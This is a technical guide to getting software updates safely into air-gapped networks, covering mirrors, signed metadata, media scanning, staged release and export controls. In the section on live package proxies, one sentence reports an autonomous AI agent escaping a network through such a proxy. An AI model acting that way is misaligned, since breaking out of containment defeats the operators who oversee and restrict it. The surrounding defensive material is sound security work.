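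For Windows, the standard tool is Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), which downloads updates once and distributes them to an organisation's computers. A site runs one WSUS server on each side of the air gap. In the procedure in Microsoft's *Set Up a Disconnected Network (Import and Export Updates)*, written for older versions of Windows Server, administrators match the two servers' settings for languages and installation files, copy the update files across, and then export the metadata (descriptions of the updates) from the connected server's database and import it into the other. The files go first because WSUS reports a failed download if it finds a description without its file. Staff can copy just the new files each time, but every export contains all the metadata.

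Microsoft's newer instructions for its Office applications use the same export and import commands, and list the content of each update as about 10 GB. The export leaves out approvals, so administrators on the isolated side have to approve updates again, which gives them another chance to stop one.

Microsoft has deprecated WSUS. In November 2024, a Microsoft employee wrote that its retirement was about ten years away and that the company had nothing to share yet for air-gapped sites.

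Container images need a different tool. OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift software for running containers, uses one called oc-mirror. An administrator lists the wanted releases and images, and oc-mirror downloads them on an internet-connected machine and packs them into an archive. Staff carry the archive across the air gap, and oc-mirror loads it into a private registry, a server that stores container images. Later archives contain only new images.

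The tool also rewrites the administrator's list to identify each image by its digest, a hash of its contents. A publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a different image at any time, but a digest always refers to the same one. Administrators have to apply the signatures for OKD releases to the cluster separately. The tool does not remove old images automatically, so a vulnerable version stays in the mirror until someone deletes it.

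The size of the transfer depends largely on what staff choose to mirror. Red Hat's *Mirroring in disconnected environments* puts the images for one OpenShift release at about 12 GB, or about 358 GB with Red Hat's catalogue of add-ons. The larger set would take 15 single-layer Blu-ray discs.

### Mirrors and live proxies

An offline mirror changes only when someone carries in new files. A package proxy looks the same to users, but when a computer requests a package the proxy has not stored, it fetches the package from the internet. A network that depends on such a proxy is therefore not air-gapped. Malware can hide data in the proxy's outgoing requests or attack the proxy to reach the internet. Sonatype describes a recent intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that escaped through this kind of proxy.

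The oc-mirror tool can also copy images straight from the internet into the private registry, without an archive. OKD describes this method for "partially disconnected" environments, because the machine that runs the tool must reach both the internet and the registry.

Operators can test whether their system is a mirror by requesting a harmless package that nobody has imported. A mirror returns an error, but if the package arrives, the network has a live route out.

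### What a signature check lacks offline

Verifying a signature requires only the file, the signature and the signer's public key, so an isolated computer can do it. But the computer has no information about what has changed outside since the last transfer.

An isolated computer may still trust a certificate that has been revoked. Windows computers with internet access download lists of trusted and untrusted certificates from Microsoft every day. For isolated networks, Microsoft's *Configure trusted roots and disallowed certificates in Windows* explains how to collect these lists on a connected machine and, if there is no network link, carry them across on removable storage. The lists take up about 1.5 MB, so staff can include them in every transfer. An administrator can also check when a computer last updated its copy. The untrusted list does not replace the revocation lists that certificate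 authorities publish, so staff also have to bring those in to catch revoked certificates such as those stolen from Realtek and JMicron.

An isolated computer checks expiry dates against its own clock, which it cannot correct from the internet. If the clock runs months behind, the computer can accept expired files. An isolated network therefore needs its own reliable time source, such as a satellite receiver. APT, the update tool of the Linux system Debian, has a setting that turns off all date checks, intended for machines with unreliable clocks.

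Finally, the computer cannot know the newest version of anything. It can only compare the releases that staff have carried in.

### Replaying old releases and withholding new ones

An attacker can exploit these gaps without stealing a key or writing malware. Launchpad (2008), a bug tracker used by the Linux system Ubuntu, describes how a malicious mirror could serve correctly signed but outdated package lists. Users' computers would accept the lists and miss the fixes for newly discovered flaws.

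The same trick works on a staging host. An attacker who controls the mirror it downloads from could supply last spring's release every month. The signatures would be valid, and the hashes in the site's manifest would match.

TUF's *Security* describes several forms of this attack. In a rollback, the attacker supplies files older than those the computer has already received. In a freeze, the attacker keeps presenting the same files, so the computer never detects that newer ones exist. A mix-and-match attack combines files that the vendor never published together, such as a new program and an old, vulnerable component.

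Debian's first remedy for replay attacks was an expiry date. Palfrader (2008), in *preventing replay attacks against the security archive*, proposed adding a "Valid-Until" field to the signed file that describes a repository. APT refuses the file after that date and has to fetch a newer one, according to Ubuntu's *Valid-Until configuration for distribution series*.

Expiry dates alone could not stop an attacker from hiding security fixes. In a 2017 bug report on Debian's *apt*, Jakub Wilk pointed out that an attacker could replace the security repository's files with those from Debian's main repository, which were genuine and current. A reply suggested tying each repository to its own key, so that APT would reject files signed with any other.

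### Signed metadata with expiry dates

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification that combines these defences. The vendor publishes four main signed files alongside the software:

- The root file lists the keys that computers should trust for the other files.
- The targets file lists the size and hash of each piece of software.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file, which prevents mix-and-match attacks.
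- The timestamp file contains the hash of the current snapshot file. An automated process signs it again at short intervals, even if the software has not changed.

Each file has a version number and an expiry date. A computer checks the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, then checks the software against the hash. It rejects a file with a lower version number than the one it already trusts, which stops a rollback. If a file has expired, the computer abandons the update and reports a possible freeze.

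The version check relies on the computer's record of earlier timestamps. A newly installed machine has no such record, so it would accept an old timestamp that had not yet expired. The expiry date then limits how old the replayed files can be.

The vendor keeps most keys offline and can require several signatures on a file so that a thief with one key cannot approve malicious software. The timestamp key has to stay online because a machine uses it so often. Someone who stole it could prolong a freeze but not add software to the targets file.

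### When a transfer is late

An expiry date does not show whether updates are late because of an attack or a delayed courier. If the metadata expires before the next transfer, computers refuse to update from the mirror, even if it holds fixes they have not installed.

Debian's *apt-get ignores apt.conf option "Acquire::Max-ValidTime" on amd64* (2011) describes an internal mirror that an organisation refreshed at set intervals. The security metadata was valid for 10 days, and APT rejected it when computers tried to update a few days after it expired. The administrators tried to extend the period to 14 days, but the setting had no effect on their 64-bit machines. They turned off the expiry check on those machines, leaving the machines open to replayed metadata of any age.

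Debian's developers could not settle on how long Release files should stay valid. One wrote in Debian's *please consider to strongly tighten the validity period of Release files* (2014) that "there is no right value for this configuration parameter". A short period limits how long an attacker can replay an old release, while a long one tolerates slow mirrors. The developer also noted that attackers were exploiting new flaws ever faster, which favours a short period. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat it addresses as narrow. That threat is more serious on an isolated network, whose computers have no other way to learn that a newer release exists.

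A site can simplify the checks by dividing them between connected and isolated computers. The staging host checks the vendor's expiry dates at download, while it has internet access and an accurate clock. The second approver then signs a manifest with a sequence number and an expiry date that suits the site's schedule. Isolated computers still verify the vendor's signatures, but they use the manifest to judge whether the files are current.

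If the approver signs a bundle every Monday and the isolated computers receive it on Wednesday, Monday's manifest must stay valid for nine days to last until the next delivery, or 16 days if the site wants to tolerate one missed transfer. With the 16-day limit, an attacker who withheld new bundles could go unnoticed for at most 16 days after the last genuine signing. On a quarterly schedule, tolerating one missed transfer would require a manifest valid for about six months, so staff would need another way to confirm that transfers were arriving, such as a telephone call.

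The drawback is that the isolated side now relies on the connected side to judge what is current. Staff on the isolated side can still read the vendor's own dates in the metadata. A two-month-old date in this week's bundle is worth asking about, particularly if the vendor normally re-signs the metadata every few days.

Computers that fall behind on updates can recover without a reinstallation. In VMware's tests of TUF software, a computer with an expired saved timestamp file updates successfully once it receives fresh metadata.

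### Getting and replacing the vendor's keys

Every check on the isolated side depends on having the right public key. TUF relies on a trusted copy of the root file arriving with the update software by a separate, secure route, and does not itself secure that first installation. Likewise, according to APT's manual, a default Debian installation already contains the keys for the standard repositories, and users need a trusted channel to obtain any others.

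On an isolated network, trust in vendors starts with the installation discs and the first keys that staff carry in. Staff can compare a key's fingerprint, a short hash that identifies it, with one they obtained separately, for example by calling the vendor on a number from the contract. They should not rely on a key that arrives with the update it is meant to verify, because someone who forged the update could have supplied the key as well.

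When vendors replace a signing key, they use the old key to authenticate the new one. Debian distributes new keys in an ordinary software package. In TUF, the vendor signs the new root file with both the old and new keys. Each computer must process the root files in order, so one with version 3 needs versions 4 and 5 before it can accept version 6. Staff who refresh a TUF mirror therefore have to copy every root file issued since the last transfer, not just the latest.

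A long delay can break this chain in Debian. If the old key expires before the package with the new keys arrives, APT cannot verify the repository that supplies it. Glaubitz (2020), in *apt ignoring check-valid-until flag*, noted that disabling the metadata expiry check does not help when the signing key itself has expired. Staff then have to carry in the new key by hand and check its fingerprint again.

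### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows only whose key signed the software, not that the software is safe or that the vendor meant to sign it. APT's manual says that trusting a repository means trusting its maintainer, not trusting that its packages are free of malicious code. It adds that APT's checks give no protection if attackers compromise the master server or the key that signs the repository's metadata.

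TUF limits the damage from some key thefts, but not all. If attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the required number of signatures, its specification advises operators to assume that malware has already taken over the affected machines. Extra signatures also don't help if attackers alter the software before the vendor's staff sign it, so a staging host that followed every step above would have approved the signed 3CX installer.

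Staff can gain some protection by holding non-urgent updates for a week or two, then using the staging host's internet access to check for public warnings before they seal the bundle. The delay makes little sense when an update fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already trying to exploit.

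## Scanning media and files before they cross

The checks on the staging host show that an update came from its vendor, but not whether the vendor's copy already contained malware. They also provide little information about drives that contractors or colleagues bring in. Operators also use a scanning station, a dedicated machine that checks removable media and files for malware before they cross. In Britain, some practitioners call this a "sheep dip", after the bath that rids sheep of parasites.

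### What happens at the station

The station belongs on the connected side, preferably with no network link of its own. A careful routine runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff register the drive, recording its serial number, who brought it and which request it answers.
2. They plug it into the station, which opens it read-only with AutoRun switched off.
3. The station unpacks any archives and runs every file through antivirus engines from several makers.
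4. If an engine flags a file, the station quarantines it until a reviewer decides what to do.
5. The station copies the cleared files to new or freshly erased media that the organisation owns, and staff compare the copies with the signed manifest.
6. A courier carries the new media across. The original never crosses, even if it is a disc from the organisation's own staging host.

The copying in step 5 can keep out malware that every scanning engine misses. Agent.btz put its own files next to the user's, so copying only the files on the manifest would have left the worm behind. Copying does not help when the malware is inside a file the site wants, as it was in the signed 3CX installer.

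Logiq points out that copying a file to a drive and carrying it to another network is technically an import, but not necessarily a controlled one. The organisation also has to decide who may request a transfer, which checks it needs, who can release it and how staff record it.

### Official rules on portable media

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (June 2026) requires staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content, at every level of classification. They must quarantine anything that fails a check until someone has reviewed it and approved or refused its release. Active content is code that runs when someone opens a file, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. A software update is all active content, so a site has to decide in advance which programs it expects, or a reviewer will have to look at every one.

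Staff must also log every transfer, ideally recording who authorised it, what moved, when, why, how, and between which systems. For secret and top secret systems, someone must verify the whole log at least monthly, while a partial check is enough for other systems.

Australia used to require format checks as well when staff carried data into secret and top secret systems, but the Directorate withdrew that control in December 2022, according to *ISM-0658*, an entry in an unofficial tracker of the manual. Gateways must still check that files match their format, so a file carried by hand now faces fewer compulsory checks than one sent through a gateway.

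American electricity companies follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The relevant standard now in force, CIP-010-4, covers control systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. Companies must authorise who may use removable media and where, and must check the media for malicious code on a machine outside those systems.

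In March 2026 FERC approved a replacement, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which still requires the check before anyone connects the media but no longer mentions a separate machine. This probably changes little, because the drive must still be plugged into another machine to be scanned first.

The new version's start date is unclear. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) sets it as the start of the first calendar quarter that begins 24 months after the order takes effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026 and the start date as 1 April 2028. But 24 months from 26 May 2026 is 26 May 2028, so the formula would give a start date of 1 July 2028. Companies may also adopt the standard early, six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so some could have switched on 26 November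 2026.

The grid rules are looser on contractors' laptops than on drives, which must always be scanned. Under CIP-010-5, a company can meet the malware requirement for a laptop by reviewing how the contractor keeps its antivirus software up to date, and must then decide whether it needs to do anything more before connecting the laptop. If Langner is right about how Stuxnet reached Natanz, laptops need at least as much attention as drives.

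The fullest advice on handling drives comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a two-page guide for industrial plants. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), numbered SP 1334, came out in final form on 30 September 2025. NIST recommends that organisations:

- buy their own media and treat any other device as untrusted;
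- label each drive with who may use it, on which system and for what;
- scan media before and after use, on another approved machine if the equipment cannot run a scanner;
- reformat a drive before using it on different equipment;
- disable unnecessary ports, if need be with locks or epoxy;
- set up alerts for when someone inserts a drive or transfers data.

Reformatting is weaker than copying to fresh media, because it leaves a USB stick's firmware untouched.

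### Twenty engines and 10,000 clean files

Antivirus engines miss some malware and flag some harmless files. Scanning with more engines reduces the misses, at least for malware that some company has already catalogued, but increases the false alarms.

Suppose a scanning station has 20 antivirus engines, and each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean files. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 pass a clean file is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent, so about 2 per cent of clean files set off at least one engine. In a bundle of 10,000 clean files, which is not large for a software mirror, that is about 200 false alarms.

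| Rule for stopping a file | Clean files stopped out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One engine, which flags it | 10 |
| Five engines, any of which flags it | 50 |
| 20 engines, any of which flags it | 198 |
| 20 engines, at least two of which flag it | 2 |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 198 flagged files, the review takes 33 hours. If the bundle also contains one piece of known malware, the reviewer has to pick it out from 199 alarms, after a run of false alarms has led them to expect another.

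Requiring two engines to flag a file before the station blocks it nearly eliminates false alarms. But the station then also passes malware that only one engine detects, and often only one engine detects new malware until other companies add it to their products.

The engines are not fully independent, because antivirus makers exchange samples and some license their engines to others. If all 20 made the same mistakes, they would flag only 10 clean files in total. The real number is probably between 10 and 198, and a site can find its own by counting the clean files its engines flag.

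Reviewers can clear many alarms by checking the vendor's signature and published hash. A valid signature is a good reason to dismiss an alarm about a corrupted download, but a poor reason to dismiss one about what the program does. In March 2023, some customers' security software flagged the 3CX phone program about a week before the company confirmed that attackers had tampered with it. The program came from 3CX and was correctly signed, and customers discussed on the company's forum whether the alert was a false alarm.

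The station is much less effective against new malware whose makers have prepared for the scan. They can obtain the same commercial engines, run the implant through each and alter it until none reacts. Every engine then misses it for the same reason, so using 20 engines is no better than using one. If each engine instead had an even chance of catching an unfamiliar implant, and the chances were independent, all 20 would miss it only about once in a million times.

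Multi-engine scanning is good at stopping common worms and malware that has circulated for a while, which is useful when people carry drives between many computers. Scanners are unlikely to detect a new implant until their signatures are updated, so staff can keep a copy of everything that crosses and rescan it each month. If an engine later flags a file, staff can use the transfer log to find which isolated systems received it.

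### Rebuilding files into a safe form

Another technique, which vendors call content disarm and reconstruction, copies the useful contents of an incoming file into a new file and discards the original. The software does not need to recognise malware to do this.

*Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from the vendor Glasswall, describes software that breaks a file into its parts and compares them with the format's specification. The software repairs any part that does not conform, removes active content such as macros, and checks that the result still works. Deep Secure's *Government Safely Uploading Data* (2020) describes a similar service that rebuilt every document and image citizens uploaded to a government portal.

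Rebuilding files requires no malware signatures, so it suits networks that are hard to keep up to date. Glasswall reports that a British agency used it to import terabytes of files within days, instead of scanning each one on a separate computer, and had "complete confidence" that no malicious content remained. The reported speed is more plausible than that assurance, which no such tool can guarantee because the rebuilding software may have faults of its own.

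The NCSC built its older pattern for importing data on a related idea, known as "transform and verify". The NCSC meant the pattern to solve the problem of bringing in information from an untrusted source without accidentally bringing in malware. As vendors implement it, a document crosses in four steps:

1. Software on the less trusted side converts the document into a much simpler format.
2. The simple file passes through a diode or similar device, and hardware checks that its structure is valid.
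3. A further check establishes that the contents make sense for the program that will use them.
4. Software on the protected side turns the simple file back into a document, and the destination system refuses to run any active code.

The conversion software has to read the hostile document, so an attacker may take it over. But it runs on the less trusted side, and its output must still pass a check that the attacker cannot alter. The check can be strict because the output format is simple. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes running the check on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers configure for a single task. Such a chip has no operating system for an attacker to exploit, but it handles complicated formats badly, so software does the conversion.

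Real documents make each of these steps harder. A Word file can contain a spreadsheet, which can contain an image, so the converter has to treat every embedded file in the same way, as Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) explains. It also has to reliably identify the type of each file it receives. *Safe Documents*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a programme to find simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions, and to build tools that translate ordinary files into them.

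The NCSC is deprecating this pattern and its counterpart for exports, according to Digital Watch. Until the promised templates appear, converting a file and then checking it is still a sound way to handle documents.

### Why installers cannot be rebuilt

Rebuilding works on a document because the software can keep the words and pictures the reader wants and discard everything else. It does not work on an installer, because the active content it would remove is the code the user wants.

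Even a harmless change to an update would break the vendor's signature, because the vendor signs a hash of the file and changing one byte changes the hash. The isolated computers would then reject the update unless staff switched off the check that protects against tampering.

An operator could sign the rebuilt program with its own key, but the isolated side would then be trusting the operator's tool instead of the vendor, and could no longer detect changes made by the tool itself. Current versions of Windows also block most drivers that lack Microsoft's signature, even if the operator trusts them.

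The other possibility is to wrap the program. Software on the connected side packs it, unaltered, into a simple container whose structure hardware can verify, and software on the isolated side unpacks it. Because the program's bytes don't change, its signature remains valid, but any malware in it also gets through. Glasswall makes the same objection to wrapping documents, though its brochure also says its product can handle binary files and software pipelines.

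Some files that arrive with an update, such as manuals, release notes and diagrams, can still be rebuilt. Rebuilding would only partly work for engineering projects. A tool that could parse Siemens's Step 7 format could have kept the controller program and the equipment description and dropped the Windows code that Stuxnet had added. But each engineering format would need its own tool, and a malicious controller program would still get through.

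To check the program itself, the isolated side has to rely on the vendor's signature, the manifest, the scan and a trial run on a test machine.

### Attacks on the station itself

Attackers can target a scanning station through the files it scans. To look inside an archive, an installer or a disk image, a scanning engine has to parse it, which means reading its structure and identifying each part. According to MITRE's *MID-088*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, parsers frequently have flaws that attackers can exploit with a malicious file.

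Such flaws have turned up in well-known scanners. In May 2017 Microsoft fixed one in the engine behind Windows Defender that let an attacker take over a computer when it scanned a specially made file. In February 2023 Cisco fixed a similar flaw in the code that ClamAV, a free scanner, uses to read a type of Apple disk image. An attacker needed only to get the file scanned, and a scanning station scans the files people bring to it.

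MITRE also describes a subtler problem, in which two parsers interpret the same file differently. A scanner might find only harmless files in an archive, while the program on the isolated side extracts something else from it. Transferring the unpacked files instead of the archive avoids this, but makes it impossible to verify any signature on the whole archive.

Better-built parsers would help. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus advises developers to generate the code that checks incoming data from a formal model of the format, so that it provably covers every rule. Buyers of commercial antivirus engines cannot do this themselves, and each engine they add brings more parsers. The twentieth engine may therefore make a station easier to attack without helping against an implant whose makers have already tested it.

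Antivirus signature updates create another way in. A station that downloads them directly needs an internet connection, and one that stays offline needs its own small transfer, with the same checks on origin as any other update. Attackers spread malware through the South Korean military's antivirus server in 2016, which is a reason to take that transfer seriously.

The station also touches every drive, so malware that took it over could add itself to each batch of clean media. Operators can limit this in several ways:

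- Starting the station from read-only media means that an infection does not survive a restart, and staff can restart it between batches. NERC's grid standard accepts the same measure for portable computers.
- Running each engine in its own virtual machine keeps a compromised engine away from the others and from the software that writes the new media.
- Using separate stations for incoming and outgoing media prevents one infected machine from carrying data in both directions.
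- Checking the manifest again on the isolated side reveals anything the station has added or changed, provided that the station never holds the key that signs it.

### USB devices that pose as keyboards

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device reports what type it is, and the computer generally accepts that report. A device that looks like a memory stick can therefore identify itself as a keyboard and begin typing commands. The scanner finds nothing wrong because there may be no file to scan, and turning off AutoRun doesn't help because Windows treats the commands as the user's own.

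In 2014 the German researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could turn ordinary USB sticks into such devices by rewriting the sticks' firmware. In January 2022 the FBI warned that a criminal group known as FIN7 had been mailing purpose-made ones to American companies, in packages made to look like Amazon gifts or official health guidance.

Two measures in NIST's guide apply to USB sticks that act as keyboards, although the guide does not discuss keyboards. Organisations that use only media they bought themselves are less likely to plug in a doctored stick, and a list of permitted devices can block everything else. An attacker who knows an approved model can get past the list by copying its identification numbers, because the device supplies these itself. A rule that the station accepts storage devices and refuses any new keyboard is harder to get round, since the device has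 to present itself as a keyboard to type.

Copying files to fresh media also keeps a tampered USB stick away from the isolated computer, though the stick can still type commands into the scanning station. If the fresh media are optical discs, they contain no chip that could imitate another device.

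## Testing and releasing updates, and controlling what comes back out

A bundle that reaches the isolated side with valid signatures and a clean scan may still be harmful, as the signed 3CX installer was. Before it reaches any machine that matters, staff there can run the software and watch what it does. They work in this order:

1. Someone other than the courier loads the bundle onto a second staging host, which can reach the test system and nothing else.
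2. The host checks the approver's signature on the manifest, its sequence number and expiry date, the vendors' own signatures and the hash of every file. It rejects any file that is not on the list.
3. Staff install the update on a test system that records what the software does.
4. They release it to a few working machines and wait.
5. They release it to the rest from an internal mirror.
6. They keep the previous version, and a way of returning to it that they have already tried on the test system.

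The staging host opens the same files that could compromise a scanning station, so staff should wipe it between bundles. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) recommends confirming a patch's authenticity and integrity before testing it and again before installing it. The second check would catch a change made on the staging host in between.

### Releasing in stages

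Souppaya and Scarfone call the first machines to receive a patch "canaries". For a large routine release, they suggest a first round of a few days with technically skilled users and a second of a few weeks with volunteers from across the organisation. In an emergency, the first round can shrink to a few hours or even minutes.

Testing an update on a small first group of machines reliably catches only common faults. If an update breaks one machine in 50, five machines picked at random will all be fine about nine times out of ten. Staff would need to test about 150 machines for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Picking one machine of each type is usually better, because a fault often affects only a particular model or driver.

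Waiting also leaves machines vulnerable for longer. With a weekly courier, two days of testing and three days for the first group, a patch reaches most machines an average of eight and a half days after publication. A further two-week round raises that to more than three weeks. Souppaya and Scarfone acknowledge that testing gives attackers more time and can still miss problems. An isolated network can still tolerate somewhat longer tests than a connected one.

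If an update fails, staff can uninstall it, reinstall the earlier version or restore the machine from a backup. Update tools that follow TUF refuse a lower version number than the one they last accepted, so staff cannot just put last month's repository back on the mirror. Some firmware cannot be downgraded, which justifies a longer test. Going back to an earlier version also restores the vulnerability that the patch fixed. If the update was malicious, uninstalling it may leave behind whatever it installed, so staff should rebuild the machine from a copy made before the update arrived.

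### What a test in isolation can reveal

The test system should record which programs start, which files and settings change, and which outside addresses the software tries to reach. Staff can then compare this record with one from the previous version.

On an isolated network, an attempt to reach an outside address is a strong sign of malware, because no such connection should succeed and few programs have a reason to try. The NSA found Agent.btz through such an attempt. Malware is harder to spot on a connected network, where it can hide its messages among thousands of legitimate ones. Some commercial software also tries to connect, to look for updates or check its licence. Staff can switch those features off, list the attempts that remain and ask the vendor about any new one.

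The attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion product monitors networks, would have been hard to catch with this test. From March 2020 the company sent customers a signed update that contained a backdoor. Holding the update for a week or two would not have helped, because FireEye, the security company that discovered the backdoor, did not make it public until that December.

*Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how the SolarWinds backdoor avoided discovery. It did nothing for about 12 days after installation, and it stayed inactive on computers whose network name suggested a test laboratory. It shut down if it found common analysis tools. Before contacting the attackers, it looked up one of SolarWinds's own addresses, and it went no further if the lookup failed.

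An isolated test system would therefore have recorded, at most, occasional failed lookups of the vendor's own address, which look like ordinary update checks. A three-day test would have recorded none of these.

Staff can make such evasion harder by giving the test system the same naming scheme and security software as the working machines, setting its clock forward, and repeating the test with a server that imitates the internet and answers every lookup. They can also leave the test system running after the release, so that it stays days or weeks ahead of the other machines. Each measure addresses only triggers that someone has anticipated.

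Malicious code that activates only on one particular configuration is even harder to trigger in a test. Stuxnet attacked only controllers attached to specific equipment, so a test bench without that equipment would never have triggered the sabotage. But the worm also installed two drivers and replaced part of the Siemens software. Using a clean machine to compare the disk before and after installation could have revealed those changes even though the sabotage code never ran. A test should therefore look for unexplained changes as well as bad behaviour.

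### Allow-listing

Allow-listing lets a computer run only software on an approved list, whereas antivirus software permits anything not identified as malicious. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, consider allow-listing much more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware. It suits isolated networks well because it needs no fresh signatures and new software arrives only in batches.

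The list can identify a program in several ways. A file name or folder is weak evidence, since an attacker can give a malicious file a familiar name. A publisher's signature is stronger evidence and needs little upkeep, but it allows everything the vendor has signed, including old versions with known flaws. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, so staff must add new hashes with every patch and remove the old ones.

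Keeping the list up to date is a serious burden on a connected network, but on an isolated one the release procedure already produces most of the information required. The manifest gives the hash of each installer, and staff can collect the hashes of the installed files from the test system.

Many products can save this work by trusting the update software and automatically adding anything it installs to the list. An isolated site should leave that option off, because it would approve files from a malicious update too. Sedgewick and colleagues also mention having both the vendor and the organisation sign each program. If computers require both signatures, a thief who has only the vendor's key cannot get a program to run.

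An allow-list does not stop malicious code inside an update that staff have approved, but it restricts what that code can do next. The SolarWinds backdoor could do little by itself and was built to survey the computer and then install further malware. An allow-list would have blocked any of that malware that ran from a file. It might not have stopped malware that ran only in memory, as some of the later SolarWinds malware did, because Sedgewick and colleagues found that most products check files in storage and not activity in memory.

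Scripts are another weakness, since some products can only allow or block a whole scripting language. An administrator who approves Ruby for one task may therefore allow every Ruby script, including the kind the Ruby Jumper attackers used.

Sedgewick and colleagues advise first running the product in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. A product that staff have to turn off to install security updates is unsuitable.

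### Media that goes in and stays in

Malware that steals data needs a way to get it out, and a USB drive can carry it without the drive's owner knowing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020) lists seven hacking groups and malware families that have taken data out on USB devices.

The simplest defence is a rule that media used to carry updates in never comes back out. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's rules, a drive connected to a more highly classified system takes on that system's classification, unless the drive is read-only or the system can guarantee read-only access. Erasing a secret or top secret hard disk or flash drive does not lower its classification. Optical discs cannot be erased securely, so staff must destroy them to dispose of them. A site can keep each disc for a year or so before destroying it, so that it has an exact record of what crossed if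 a vendor later discloses a compromise.

Data that has to leave should go on media that staff never use for imports. A site might keep blank discs of a different colour on the isolated side and write to them only on one supervised machine. Discs that go out never return, so they cannot bring anything back in.

### Reviewing exports and sending out logs

In Australia, a person or system that the chief information security officer has approved must review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a secret or top secret system. When staff carry the data out by hand, the Australian Signals Directorate requires them to validate that signature, look for unsuitable protective markings and search all the text for keywords. Data that fails any of these checks goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it.

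The signature shows that nobody has added to the export since the review. The keyword search is better at catching mistakes than theft, because malware can encrypt or compress what it steals. It is therefore safer for reviewers to allow only short, plain files that a person can read in full.

Logs are harder to control because they are long and people outside may need them every day. Security staff on the connected side may monitor several sites, and the people who send updates need to know which ones arrived. An outward data diode can carry the logs, as long as it shares no equipment with the inward route for updates.

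Malware can hide stolen data in log entries. If 1,000 machines each send one record a minute, and each record has a 20-character field that software can fill freely, those fields could carry 28.8 MB a day, or thousands of pages of text. Replacing the field with a choice of 16 status codes lowers the limit to 0.72 MB a day, still enough for thousands of encryption keys. A single 1 kB summary a day could hold about 30 keys. The attackers would also need access to the logs on the connected side, so strict formats and short summaries are probably enough for most sites. Logs can also reveal user names and network addresses, which Agent.btz collected, so staff should remove these before sending the logs out.

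### Vendor requests for diagnostic files

When software fails, its vendor often asks for a crash dump, a copy of what the program held in memory at the time. The dump can contain passwords, encryption keys and parts of the data the program was processing, and nobody can read it by eye.

In 2023 a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into customers' email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to a crash dump from April 2021. According to that account, software failed to remove the key from the dump as it should have, and staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network. Scanning tools there missed the key, and the hackers later reached it through an engineer's account.

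In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key but still thought operational errors had let the key leave the isolated network. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a US government review board found Microsoft unable to show how the hackers had obtained the key. The crash dump is therefore only a possible explanation, but Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking crash dumps out of its production network.

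An isolated site can usually help a vendor diagnose a fault without sending a dump from a working machine. Staff can read the error code over the telephone, or reproduce the fault on the test system with invented data and keys and export that dump instead. If the fault appears only on a working machine, a cleared engineer from the vendor can examine the dump on site.

### The 2010 order on SIPRNet

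In the best-known attempt to close a return path by order, US Cyber Command issued Communications Tasking Order (CTO) 10-133 on 27 November 2010, telling all Defense Department organisations to disable writing to removable media on every SIPRNet machine. The order was aimed at insiders who use their legitimate access to copy secrets and take them out. *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (U.S. Army Information Technology Agency, 2010) gave the reason as "unauthorized data transfers routinely occur on classified networks using removable media".

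WikiLeaks had published classified military documents from Afghanistan that July and from Iraq in October, and was about to publish State Department cables. CBS News linked the restrictions to Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst whom defense officials accused of downloading classified documents. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had ordered two reviews in August, and both recommended the write ban. In *Wikileaks*, a Pentagon statement to the press, Whitman (2010) called the ban a "temporary technical solution". People who still had to move data out would work in pairs at a few supervised machines, which Whitman compared to kiosks.

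The 2008 ban that followed Agent.btz covered all use of removable media. CTO 10-133, as the Army agency described it, prohibited only writing to such media, so staff could still load patches from a disc. The order was aimed at people, but a computer that cannot write to a drive also cannot pass a worm or a thumb.dd file to it.

Takai and Ferguson told the Senate the following March (*Joint Statement for the Record*, 2011) that the department had finished disabling writes, except on about 12 per cent of machines that needed the ability for operations. They called these machines "few", but SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. Even with only one computer for every five users, 12 per cent would be about 10,000 machines. On most of the network, security software enforced the ban and reported each permitted write and blocked attempt as it happened. Elsewhere, administrators removed the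 disc drives or the software that wrote to them.

The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* told contractors to test that writing was off, name the people allowed to make transfers, and log who had made each one, for whom, and on which computer. Although the order was temporary, STIG Viewer (2013), which republishes the department's security checklists, shows that inspectors were still checking compliance with it in July 2013.

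### Measuring whether the process works

Four measures give an operator early warning of trouble.

| Measure | How to count it | What a bad figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age of installed patches | Days from the vendor's publication to installation | Slow transfers, long tests or forgotten machines |
| Exceptions | Share of transfers that skipped a step or took another route | The normal route is too slow |
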